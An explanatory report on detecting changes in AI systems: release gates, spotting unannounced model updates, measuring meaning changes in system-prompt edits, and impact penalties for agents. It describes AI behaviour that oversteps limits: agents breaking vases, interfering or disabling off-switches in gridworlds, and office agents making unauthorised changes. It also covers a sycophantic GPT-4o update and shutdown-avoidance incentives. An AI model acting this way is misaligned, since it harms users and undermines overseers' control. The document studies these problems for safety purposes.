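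The safer rule needs a lot of data. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and the new version is exactly as good as the old one for all 32 groups. Under Zhang and colleagues' general formula, about 79,000 examples per group are enough to guarantee the new version at least an 80% chance of passing with a tolerance of 0.02, and about 12,700 are enough with a tolerance of 0.05. More specialised tests can need fewer examples, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on a small public dataset of digits, the rule kept the old version every time, even when the new one had a better average. Those rejections were probably false alarms, and a company that sees many false alarms will be tempted to loosen the tolerance.

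Reusing test data, as Fibresolve's maker did with its 300 patients, can let harmful versions pass. Zhang and colleagues simulated a developer that tests 100 slightly harmful versions on the same data and releases any that passes. The developer released a harmful version in 97.5% of simulations, but in only 3.0% when the test corrected for the number of attempts.

A gate can also test consistency instead of accuracy. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes a tool that makes some changes to test sentences that should not affect the answer, such as adding a space or a typing error, and others that should, such as adding a negation. It then compares how often the old and new versions of the model respond as expected, using only sentences that both versions classify correctly before the changes. It outputs a pass or a fail that a company's release software can act on directly.

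Hossain and colleagues tried it on three successive updates of a text classifier and found 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block release. In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%, but the share of sentences that kept the same classification after a space was added fell from 69% to 45%. Distillation caused the most regressions, while storing the model at lower precision caused only one. This was a pilot with older, small language models, and the count of 16 depends partly on the threshold for failure, which a company can set freely.

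A release gate can catch only the changes that its tests measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), results from the standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the release. It began to withdraw the update four days after the rollout started. OpenAI believes the problem came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. It has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the evidence is only qualitative.

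Anthropic had a similar experience in April 2026, when it tried to make its programming assistant Claude Code less wordy by adding a single instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that several weeks of testing had shown no regressions. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it removed the instruction four days after release. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's instructions and releases riskier changes gradually.

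### Changes that nobody announces

Chishti (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, proposes that a company using someone else's model write down how the model is allowed to behave, test it on the risks of the company's own application, and block any update that fails. To do this, the company must know when the model has been updated, which it often doesn't if the model runs on the provider's servers.

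All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered dated or numbered versions. Only Anthropic documented exactly which version it had evaluated, and no provider gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report. The hosting company Replicate goes further by identifying each deployed model with a hash, a code computed from the model's contents, so a customer can check later that the contents are the same.

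Without such a code, outsiders have to infer changes from the model's answers. *You've Changed* (2025) does this by comparing the linguistic features of large samples of text. Generating that much text every hour is expensive, so more recent methods look for the smallest output that would reveal a change.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect changes in a model by sending it the single letter "x" and asking for one token in reply. Along with that token, some services return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when the model has not changed, partly because a server processes many customers' requests together. The method therefore averages repeated measurements and tests whether the averages have moved by more than chance would explain. It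 can often detect a single step of fine-tuning.

Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the token itself. At the lowest temperature, most prompts always produce the same first token, but for some prompts two tokens are tied and the model alternates between them. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie. The method finds such prompts by trial and error, records 50 answers to each and later checks whether both tokens still appear.

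The table shows each method's accuracy as an AUC, the probability that the method gives a higher change score to an altered model than to an unaltered one. Guessing would score 0.5. The costs are for hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Tied tokens | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
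| 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The figure for tied tokens comes from a later study with a different set of models, so small differences in AUC mean little. The cost differences are large enough to determine whether anyone monitors at all. One earlier project stopped after 40 days because it was spending $5 a day.

The two error rates of the tied-token method are easy to calculate. If two tokens are equally likely and the tester takes three new samples, an unchanged model has a 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% chance of producing the same token all three times, which would cause a false alarm. With eight samples, the chance is below 1%. A miss is much less likely if the change has broken the tie, because all 50 reference answers would have had to show the same token. In live monitoring, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues reduced false alarms by averaging over five prompts and counting only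 changes that lasted at least four days.

They found such changes in eight of 53 services over 23 days. The hosting company Together AI confirmed one of them in its public changelog. In that case, requests for a model from the French developer Mistral had started going to an entirely different Mistral model. The log-probability study found 37 suspected changes in 189 services over more than four months, 34 of them in open-weight models. No provider confirmed any of those. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

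Both methods detect change without showing whether it matters. New hardware can trigger an alert just as fine-tuning can, but if a provider only shortened its model's answers, there might be no alert because the first token would stay the same. Customers can probably best use these methods as a cheap first check to decide when to run a fuller test. Even this check may conflict with the provider's terms of service. In Abraham and Bucknall's sample, six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

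If the fuller test uses another model to grade the answers, an update to the grader can look like a change in the model under test. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of successive versions of models that grade essays, and in all five the new version differed in how severely it marked. Some updates made marking harsher and others made it more lenient, even between successive updates from the same provider, so a tester cannot correct for the difference with a fixed adjustment. It is safest to keep the old model's answers and have one version of the grader mark both the old and new models' answers.

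## Measuring change in meaning

Some triggers are based on edits to a text. A company may edit its agent's system prompt (the standing instructions the agent receives), its usage policy, or the statement of intended purpose that an assessment relied on. Reviewers want to see the edits that change what the text permits or requires, not those that only tidy the wording. Other triggers are based on a model's answers, which can vary in wording from run to run while their content stays the same. Both kinds need a measure of semantic change, which is a difference in what a text means.

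An agent that manages a company's files might have the instruction "delete old files after approval" in its system prompt. Changing this to "delete old files without approval" replaces one word out of five and removes the human check. Rewriting the original as "once someone signs off, remove outdated documents" replaces every word but keeps the check. Ordinary software can detect both edits by comparing characters, but it is harder to tell which one matters.

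### Embedding similarity

The cheapest method uses an embedding model, or encoder, which turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector). Training gives texts with related content similar vectors. To compare two texts with vectors u and v, a program calculates their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ = √(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²). A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. The program then treats the texts as equivalent if the value exceeds a cut-off.

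The simplest vectors count words. If the six positions stand for "delete", "old", "files", "approval", "after" and "without", the two instructions become (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1), and their similarity is 4 / (√5 × √5) = 0.8. The harmless rewording shares no words with the original, so it scores 0. Modern encoders account for synonyms and would score the rewording much higher, but they still have this problem to a lesser degree.

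In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a "drift guard" that one agent system used to check whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same thing. The guard raised an alarm if the cosine similarity between the two versions fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 edits that changed the meaning, and it caught none because the lowest score was 0.832. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.9608.

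A higher cut-off would not have fixed the guard, because 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, much the same range as the harmful edits. Even with the cut-off tuned on the test data, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of harmful edits caught and the share of faithful rewrites passed) never exceeded 58%, and guessing gives 50%. The guard did worst on changed quantities and on weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should". In one of the two test sets, every weakened obligation scored as more similar to its original than any faithful rewrite did.

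According to Frias, people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it by changing most of the words. In the audit's texts, a typical reversal and its original shared about 72% of their distinct words, compared with 6% for a full restatement. For the "after approval" and "without approval" instructions, the figure is four words out of six, or 67%.

The audit was small and used texts generated by one language model, but two larger studies found related weaknesses. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) gave 29 encoders a sentence, a true paraphrase and a version with an altered meaning. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 encoders questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, with one answer naming a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. The table shows how often the wrong text scored at least as high as the right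 one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Change | Error rate |
|---|---|
| A different number | 46% |
| A word replaced by its opposite | 31% |
| A negation added | 29% |
| Roles swapped (the tiger bites the snake, instead of the reverse) | 21% |
| A detail removed | 10% |
| A word replaced by a more general one | 9% |

The choice of encoder makes a large difference. In Li and colleagues' test, the best model reached a combined score of 0.87 and the worst 0.50. Frias also found that the two strongest encoders could separate reversals from paraphrases fairly well, with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, when both kinds of edit kept the same share of the original words. The vectors therefore hold some of the information a reviewer needs, but a single cut-off on cosine similarity extracts it poorly.

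### Why a cut-off does not transfer

Cosine similarity has no fixed scale across encoders. One encoder may score most pairs of English sentences above 0.8, while another spreads its scores over a much wider range, so 0.85 can mean "nearly identical" in one and "vaguely related" in the other. Frias examined the code of nine working similarity gates and found cut-offs from 0.30 to 0.95. Across nine encoder configurations run at five such values, the median balanced accuracy was 52.5% and the best was 70%.

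The best cut-off varies with the kind of text, even if the encoder stays the same. It moved by between 0.11 and 0.56 depending on how many words the two texts shared. Clinical protocols that repeat standard phrases will therefore need a different cut-off from loosely written office policies. Frias tried to correct for this with a gate that took word overlap into account, tuning it on one set of texts and testing it on two others. The gate reached 75% on the project's own test set but 53.3% on texts from a separate writing session, so a company that tested it only on its own examples would have missed the drop.

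Changes in meaning are also harder to detect in long passages, because one small word has less influence on the vector. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) describes two edits to a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" produced a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence produced 0.98. Any cut-off that flagged the negation would also have flagged the harmless edit.

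### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model takes two statements and estimates whether the first makes the second true, contradicts it or leaves it open. To compare two instructions, a tester first turns them into statements about what the agent does, then runs the model in both directions. If each statement entails the other, they mean the same thing. If only one entails the other, the entailed statement is broader.

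An entailment test should classify "the agent deletes old files after approval" and "the agent deletes old files without approval" as a contradiction. If an edit only drops the condition, the test needs to run in both directions. "The agent deletes old files after approval" entails "the agent deletes old files", so testing only from the original to the edited version would miss the change. The reverse test fails, because an agent that deletes old files may not have waited for approval.

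Li and colleagues kept only the altered sentences that an entailment model marked as contradictions with more than 90% confidence. Two people checked 200 of the pairs and found a real difference in meaning in 98% to 100% of them. This is encouraging for flagging changes in meaning, but a program had deliberately altered every sentence, so the result is little evidence about false alarms on faithful rewrites. Frias tested an entailment model on both kinds of edit. Its AUC was 0.831 on the first set of texts and 0.533 on the separately written set, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.71. The interval is wide because the second set had only 40 items, but the results are still too weak to justify letting that model approve edits.

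### Language models as judges

A tester can compare the meaning of two texts by giving both to a general language model and asking how similar they are. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, tried this with seven models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude and Gemini. They altered one sentence in a passage from Wikipedia and asked for a score from 0 to 100. All seven models lowered the score most for a negation, less for a changed name, and least for a swap of "and" and "or".

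The models agreed on this order but not on the scores. For a single sentence and its negation, the average score ranged from 18 for GPT-4o to 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In passages of 15 to 19 sentences with one negated, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99% of pairs a score of 90 or more, while GPT-4o did so for 16%. With a cut-off of 90, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore let almost all of these changes pass instead of about one in six. Scores also depended on the judge's instructions. Gemma 4's average score for negated passages was 81 with the original instructions, 91 without the descriptions of what each score range meant, and 64 with a rubric that put more weight on equivalence.

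System prompts are often long, so scoring the whole document is a bad way to find a missing "not". A better method is to show the judge the changed sentence in context and ask a narrow question. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) asked whether an edited restaurant review still expressed the same opinion of the food or the service. gpt-oss-120b agreed with the majority of human raters on 92% of pairs, about as often as a single human rater did. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, agreed on 77% to 84%, and most of its disagreements were changes it reported that the raters had not seen.

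*Edit Recommendation* (2026) comes closer to the file-deletion case, because its judge decided whether two instructions would lead to the same edit. The judge agreed with a human on 93 of 100 pairs. It voted three times on each pair, and on the four pairs where its votes split, it matched the human only twice. A split vote is a reasonable signal to involve a person, though four pairs is a very small sample. For the file agent, the narrow question might be "may the agent delete a file without anyone's approval?" The tester would ask the judge this question once for each version of the prompt and compare the answers.

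### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if repeated measurements agree, and valid if it tracks the change that matters. Frias's drift guard was completely reliable, since the same two texts always produce the same cosine, but it was useless because it approved every edit.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured something like both properties in seven language-model judges. The judges graded whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Human annotators had already decided which small edits changed the right answer and which altered only style, format or word order. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that changed the right answer.

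| Edit that should change the verdict | Share of cases in which it did |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
| Removing a condition | 37.9% |
| Adding an intensifier | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge, such as "may" | 21.0% |

Cutting "after approval" removes a condition. The best of the seven judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the edits that mattered. Most of the judges were small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones would probably do better. But a company that checks its judge only for consistency would never discover the missed edits, whichever model it uses.

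### How far people agree

Researchers usually check these methods against human ratings, so it matters how well the raters agree with each other. Researchers often measure this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as CAPA. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

Researchers have the longest experience of measuring change in meaning from studying words whose meanings change over time. In *SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues, 2020), a competition for software that detects such words, the organisers collected about 100,000 human judgements. For English, German and Swedish, raters read two uses of a word, often from different periods, and scored from 1 to 4 how related the meanings were. A program then grouped the uses into senses and counted each sense in an earlier and a later sample of up to 100 uses.

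The organisers turned these counts into two measures. They counted a word as "changed" if some sense occurred at most twice in one sample and at least five times in the other. They also calculated a degree of change from 0 to 1, based on the distance between the proportions of senses in the two samples. For the German word *Eintagsfliege* (a mayfly, or a passing fad), the two main senses went from 12 and 45 uses to 85 and 6. Its degree of change was high, at 0.66, but it did not count as "changed" because both senses appeared in both samples. The Swedish word *ledning* gained a sense with 14 uses, so it counted as "changed", although its degree of change was only 0.34. Whether the same human ratings trigger a review can therefore depend on the rule used.

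The raters' scores correlated at 0.58 to 0.69 in the first round, which is moderate agreement. The best software classified 68.7% of words correctly, compared with 57.6% for always answering "no change". Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, point out that the official answers also depend on the grouping method and the cut-offs. They think the organisers missed a shift in the meaning of the German word *Seminar*, from a university department towards the courses it teaches.

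Even experts can disagree about whether a term's meaning has changed. Liu, Gerdes and Deltorn (2026), in *Beyond frequency measures*, asked specialists which technical terms had changed meaning in their field. In language technology, a second expert matched the reference labels on 57.7% of 215 terms (kappa 0.37), and on only 30% of the terms labelled as changed. The cosine distance between a term's average embeddings from two periods barely correlated with the expert labels.

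Narrower questions produce much better agreement. After a pilot round to improve the guidelines, annotators for *The BD-LSC Dataset* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.86 to 0.92 when deciding whether a word was slang or standard usage. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.80 between humans scoring whether answers are accurate. Chen and colleagues' three annotators agreed on 85% of items overall but on only 40% of the edits that added a descriptive phrase, because they disagreed about whether naming something more precisely changes a claim. A policy that calls for review "if the meaning changes" leaves it unclear whether such edits require review.

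### Shifts in what a model's answers mean

Embeddings can also show how far apart two models' answers are. In August 2026, Qiao, Ding and Fan, in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, put the same 10,000 prompts to 32 models from six families and converted each answer into a vector. The distance between models A and B is the average distance between their answers:

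D(A, B) = (1/N) × (‖a₁ − b₁‖ + ‖a₂ − b₂‖ + … + ‖a_N − b_N‖)

where N is the number of prompts, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the vectors of the two answers to prompt i. On the resulting map, 21 of the 32 models had their nearest neighbour in their own family, and models from different families had moved closer together over time.

Qiao and colleagues checked the map by comparing the vectors of individual tokens in each answer instead of one vector per answer. The two methods' rankings of the 496 pairs of models had a correlation of 0.98. Rankings from three other encoders correlated with the original at 0.92 to 0.93. The map evidently shows reliably which models resemble each other. The family groupings are also some evidence that it is valid, since models from one developer should be alike.

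None of this shows that the distance would detect a small, dangerous change. Both maps use the same answers, and reversing an answer's meaning may barely move its vector. The main encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, was right only 53.7% of the time on Deng and colleagues' basic number test. Averaging also hides rare changes. If an update moved ten of the 10,000 answers by 20 units each and no others, D would be 0.02, while the two closest models in the study were 6.8 apart. Qiao and colleagues also collected only one answer per prompt, so each distance includes ordinary variation between runs. As with CAPA, a tester would need the distance between two runs of the old model as a baseline.

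Tests of specific behaviours avoid embeddings. Parikh, in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (September 2026), asked 45 models to answer yes or no about 20 choices with no right answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. A program counted the answers, and the typical cost was three cents per model. Adding "right?" to the end of a statement changed agreement by between −32 and +32 percentage points compared with a neutral question. In the Claude family, the effect went from +7 in older models to −32 in newer ones, so the newer models agree less often when a user seeks agreement.

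With "maybe?" instead of "right?", agreement rose above the neutral level in all 45 models, by 19.6 points on average, and was 25 points higher than with "right?". Parikh notes that "maybe?" also weakens the claim, so the models may partly have been agreeing to something different. Still, a tester who used only "right?" could conclude that a new model had stopped flattering its users, when using only "maybe?" could have led to the opposite conclusion. Keeping the wording fixed across versions makes the comparison fair, but testers need several wordings to find out whether the result is general.

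For open-ended answers, Parikh had language models label each transcript and compared the labels with a person's. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 to 0.87 for most of the behaviours behind the main findings, but 0.54 for whether a model had cited its own nature or rules. A trigger could reasonably use the labels with higher agreement, but a person would need to check the label for citing nature or rules.

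### Good enough to flag, not to clear

Current measures are reliable enough to flag a contradiction between two versions of an instruction, a large shift in a model's answers, or a change in a specific behaviour that testers have defined in advance. They cannot establish that an edit to a permission, an obligation, a quantity or an approval rule is safe to accept without review. The same is true of a model update, even if the average distance between the old and new models' answers is small.

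Chen and colleagues' figures show why the same judge can be useful for choosing which edits to review but unsafe for deciding which can skip review. If 50 of 1,000 edits to a company's instructions removed a condition and the rest were harmless, a judge with the average performance in that study would flag about 19 of the 50 and about 52 of the other 950. Roughly one in four flagged edits would be a real problem, compared with one in twenty of all edits, so the flagged edits would be worth a reviewer's time. But if the company let every unflagged edit through, about 31 of the 50 edits that removed a condition would go into use without review.

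Clearing by similarity is acceptable where a miss does little harm, as when a program removes near-duplicate articles from a reading list. It is riskier for the file agent, and also unnecessary, because a system prompt has few lines that grant permission to delete, send or pay, and a plain text comparison catches every edit to them. A person can read all of these edits, and the judge's score can help decide which to read first. Nobody can read all of a model's answers, so the practical choice there is to test the behaviours that matter most, follow up any alarm, and have people read a random sample of the answers that raised none.

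## Measuring an agent's side effects on the world

Tests of a model's answers show what changed inside the system. A system that acts as an agent also changes files, calendars and rooms, and someone has to decide which of those changes matter. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the example of an agent rewarded for getting from one point to another as quickly as possible, with a vase on the shortest path. The agent breaks the vase because the designer included no penalty for doing so.

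The broken vase is a side effect, a change that the task did not require. But an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette. The difficulty is to discourage side effects while still allowing the changes a task requires, without relying on the designer to anticipate each side effect.

### Why a list of forbidden effects fails

A list of forbidden actions, such as breaking vases, can never cover every harmful side effect. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) explain in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that writing such a list gets harder as an AI becomes more powerful, because each new ability creates new ways to do damage. An AI told to filter spam could succeed by shutting down the internet, and one told to cure a patient's cancer could kill the patient, which also destroys the cancer cells. If the designer adds "and don't kill anyone", the AI might imprison people instead.

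They propose defining "low impact" in general and building it into the AI's goal:

U = u − μ × R

Here u measures success at the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. Only u has an upper limit, so the AI cannot justify an enormous impact by doing its task extremely well.

To measure R, they compare the world with the AI switched on to the world in which nobody managed to switch it on. Any difference at all between the two would be too strict a test, because even a tiny physical change eventually moves atoms everywhere. They suggest tracking millions or billions of varied quantities instead, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and closing prices in Shanghai. Nobody needs to care about Io. The hope is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of these quantities. One version of the measure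 is

R = the largest value of |P(w | AI on) − P(w | AI off)|

where w is any combination of readings and P is its probability as the AI estimates it.

Using probabilities excludes accidents that nobody could have foreseen. Suppose the AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and the voter therefore votes for Alice, who wins by one vote. The effect is large, but the AI could not have predicted it, so its estimates barely change. However, the formula could miss widespread changes. With billions of quantities, every exact combination is extremely improbable whether the AI is on or off, so the largest difference in probability could stay close to zero even if the AI had shifted most of the readings. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula as only one option among several.

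Requiring an AI to have low impact would also rule out large changes that people want, such as deflecting an asteroid. One proposal for this case uses two AIs, one to calculate the horizontal aim of a laser and the other to calculate the vertical aim. Each AI assesses its impact as if the other were off. The laser would then miss anyway, so giving the right answer would have little impact. In fact both are on, and the laser hits. The scheme fails if either AI can detect the other.

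### What to compare the world with

All this was theory. Krakovna and colleagues made the idea small enough to test by subtracting an impact penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The designer has to choose a baseline state and a deviation measure d, which correspond to the first two parts of any change trigger. Krakovna and colleagues show that either choice can go wrong independently of the other.

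The simplest baseline is the starting state, meaning the world as it was when the agent began. This works if only the agent changes anything. In a sushi restaurant, though, a conveyor belt may be carrying a dish to a customer who will eat it. Eating the sushi would irreversibly change the world from its starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. An office agent with the same baseline might have reason to stop people from editing their own files.

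Inaction from the start is a better baseline when other people also change the world. The agent compares the current state with what would have happened if it had never acted, and the customer eats the sushi in both cases. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent's task is to save it. After the rescue, the agent is penalized at every step because the vase is broken in the baseline. It can collect its reward for the rescue, then avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break, which is called offsetting.

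*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything that has already happened. The agent is penalized once, when it moves the vase, and gains nothing by putting it back.

This baseline has problems of its own. Inaction is harmless for a cleaning robot, but Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, point out that a driving agent might find it least disruptive to take its hands off the wheel. Using inaction at each step as the baseline also removes the agent's incentive to tidy up after itself. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for that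 future damage when it opens the door, and it earns nothing for closing the door behind it. A good baseline would reward closing the door but not putting the rescued vase back on the belt, and Lindner and colleagues conclude that no existing baseline does this.

### How far the world has moved

A natural deviation measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. For two states x and y, let N be the number of steps that the agent needs to get from x to y. The reachability of y from x is

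R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any strategy achieves

where γ is a discount of at most 1. If γ is 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The simplest penalty, unreachability, is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state. It takes its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking another ninety-nine.

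Relative reachability corrects this by counting how many states the agent has put out of reach. If s is the current state, b the baseline and there are M possible states x, then

d = (1/M) × the sum over all x of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

For example, a world might have ten states, all of which the agent could still reach if it did nothing, with γ set to 1. If pushing a box against a wall leaves seven states reachable, d is 0.3. If pushing it into a corner leaves only two, d is 0.8. The agent therefore has a reason to prefer the wall, even if neither push can be completely undone.

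Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals, which have nothing to do with its task and may even be random. For each goal i, Qᵢ(a) is the most reward the agent could still earn towards that goal if it took action a now and then pursued the goal as well as possible. An action has a high impact if it changes these values a lot:

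penalty(a) = |Q₁(a) − Q₁(nothing)| + … + |Qₙ(a) − Qₙ(nothing)|

scale = Q₁(nothing) + … + Qₙ(nothing)

AUP reward = task reward − λ × penalty(a) / scale

Here λ has the same role as β. In an invented example, the agent in front of the vase has two auxiliary goals, to put flowers in the vase and to reach the window. Each route counts as a single action, and λ is 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' tests.

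| | Do nothing | Walk round the vase | Walk through the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q₁, flowers in the vase | 10 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Q₂, reach the window | 10 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| Penalty / scale | 0 | 0.3 / 20 = 0.015 | 10.2 / 20 = 0.51 |
| Task reward | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| AUP reward | 0 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

Walking around the vase is reversible and changes both values slightly. Walking through it makes the flower goal permanently impossible. The penalty makes the agent take the longer route instead of breaking the vase to gain 0.10.

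AUP also penalises increases, such as the extra 0.2 for the window. Turner and colleagues include them to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent that is about to be shut down can achieve almost nothing, so avoiding shutdown raises its prospects for nearly every goal, and a penalty on decreases alone would not count this. The drawback is that AUP also penalises harmless gains in ability.

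### Gridworld experiments

The first tests took place in gridworlds, simulated rooms of a few squares in which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. Turner and colleagues built or borrowed five of them. In each, the agent could do its task with or without a particular side effect: jamming a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to somebody. The reward function did not include any of these side effects. The agents had 30 random auxiliary goals, and most of them planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the room. The table shows which versions achieved the best outcome.

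| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, inaction at each step | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction from the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, penalising only decreases | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

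Relative reachability did worse than AUP here, but this is weak evidence about whether to measure changes in states or in goals. The version Turner and colleagues tested used a baseline of inaction from the start and penalised only decreases, and its two failures are the same ones those choices caused in AUP. They expected it to pass all five tests with their own baseline and a penalty on increases. More surprisingly, AUP needed as few as five random auxiliary goals, which suggests that an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others.

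Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and deviation measure in the sushi, vase and box worlds, with 20 repetitions of each. They scaled the scores so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired behaviour. Relative reachability and AUP both scored 0 in the sushi world when the baseline was the starting state. The discounted version of relative reachability scored 0 in the vase world when the baseline was inaction from the start. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 and 0.98 in those two worlds, respectively, so a badly designed penalty caused the behaviour it was meant to prevent. In the box world, unreachability scored 0 with every baseline. Relative reachability and AUP did well in all three worlds when the baseline was inaction at each step.

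These are early results from worlds with dozens of states, which the researchers chose or designed to expose particular faults. Krakovna and colleagues also picked the best β for each world using a score hidden from the agent. A company deploying an agent in an office would have no such score. Krakovna and colleagues describe passing these tests as a "bare minimum" for an agent that is safe and useful.

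### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to provide a harder test. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a board is alive or dead. A dead square comes alive if it has exactly three live neighbours, and a live square dies unless it has two or three. Under these rules, a small disturbance can grow into a large one many steps later. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red ones, then leaves through an exit. Wainwright and Eckersley deliberately left the fragile green patterns nearby out of the score, because an agent trained to protect them would only have learned to avoid one specific side effect.

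To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley run the board for another 1,000 steps after the agent has finished and record how often each square is green. They do the same for a copy of the board that the agent never touched. The score is the least work needed to rearrange one pattern of green into the other. Averaging over many steps matters because some boards contain random elements, so there is no single state that would have occurred without the agent.

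*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks with only one auxiliary goal. An agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to summarise the agent's view of the board as a single number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number high. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, then trained on its real task with the AUP penalty. The paper compared this agent with one trained using PPO, a standard training algorithm, without a penalty.

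| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Task reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green squares | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red patterns | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns, many green squares | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, random new growth | 39% | 111% |

The agent did less damage in all four tasks and lost reward in only one. The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the default settings reduced side effects to just over half of PPO's level, instead of 28%. The main results also come from the boards the agents trained on. When every episode used a new board, side effects tended to rise, though they stayed below PPO's.

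Turner and colleagues also tried a crude penalty that counted the squares differing from the start. The agent caused fewer side effects with this penalty than with AUP on the second and third tasks, where nothing moves unless the agent disturbs it. But it wandered and usually earned nothing on the fourth, where new growth appears at random. Using the starting state as a baseline had the same weakness in the sushi world.

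### Side effects of language-model agents

Agents built on language models do not usually compute an impact penalty, but researchers have begun to measure their side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers wrote down which changes the user had authorised. A program then compared this list with every change that the agent made:

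side effects = changes made − changes authorised

In one task, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage. An agent that also comments on the linked internal ticket has made an unauthorised change, even if the comment is helpful. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two models completed similar shares of the tasks. About half of the runs with unauthorised changes affected someone outside the organisation, and the agent usually cannot undo changes of that kind.

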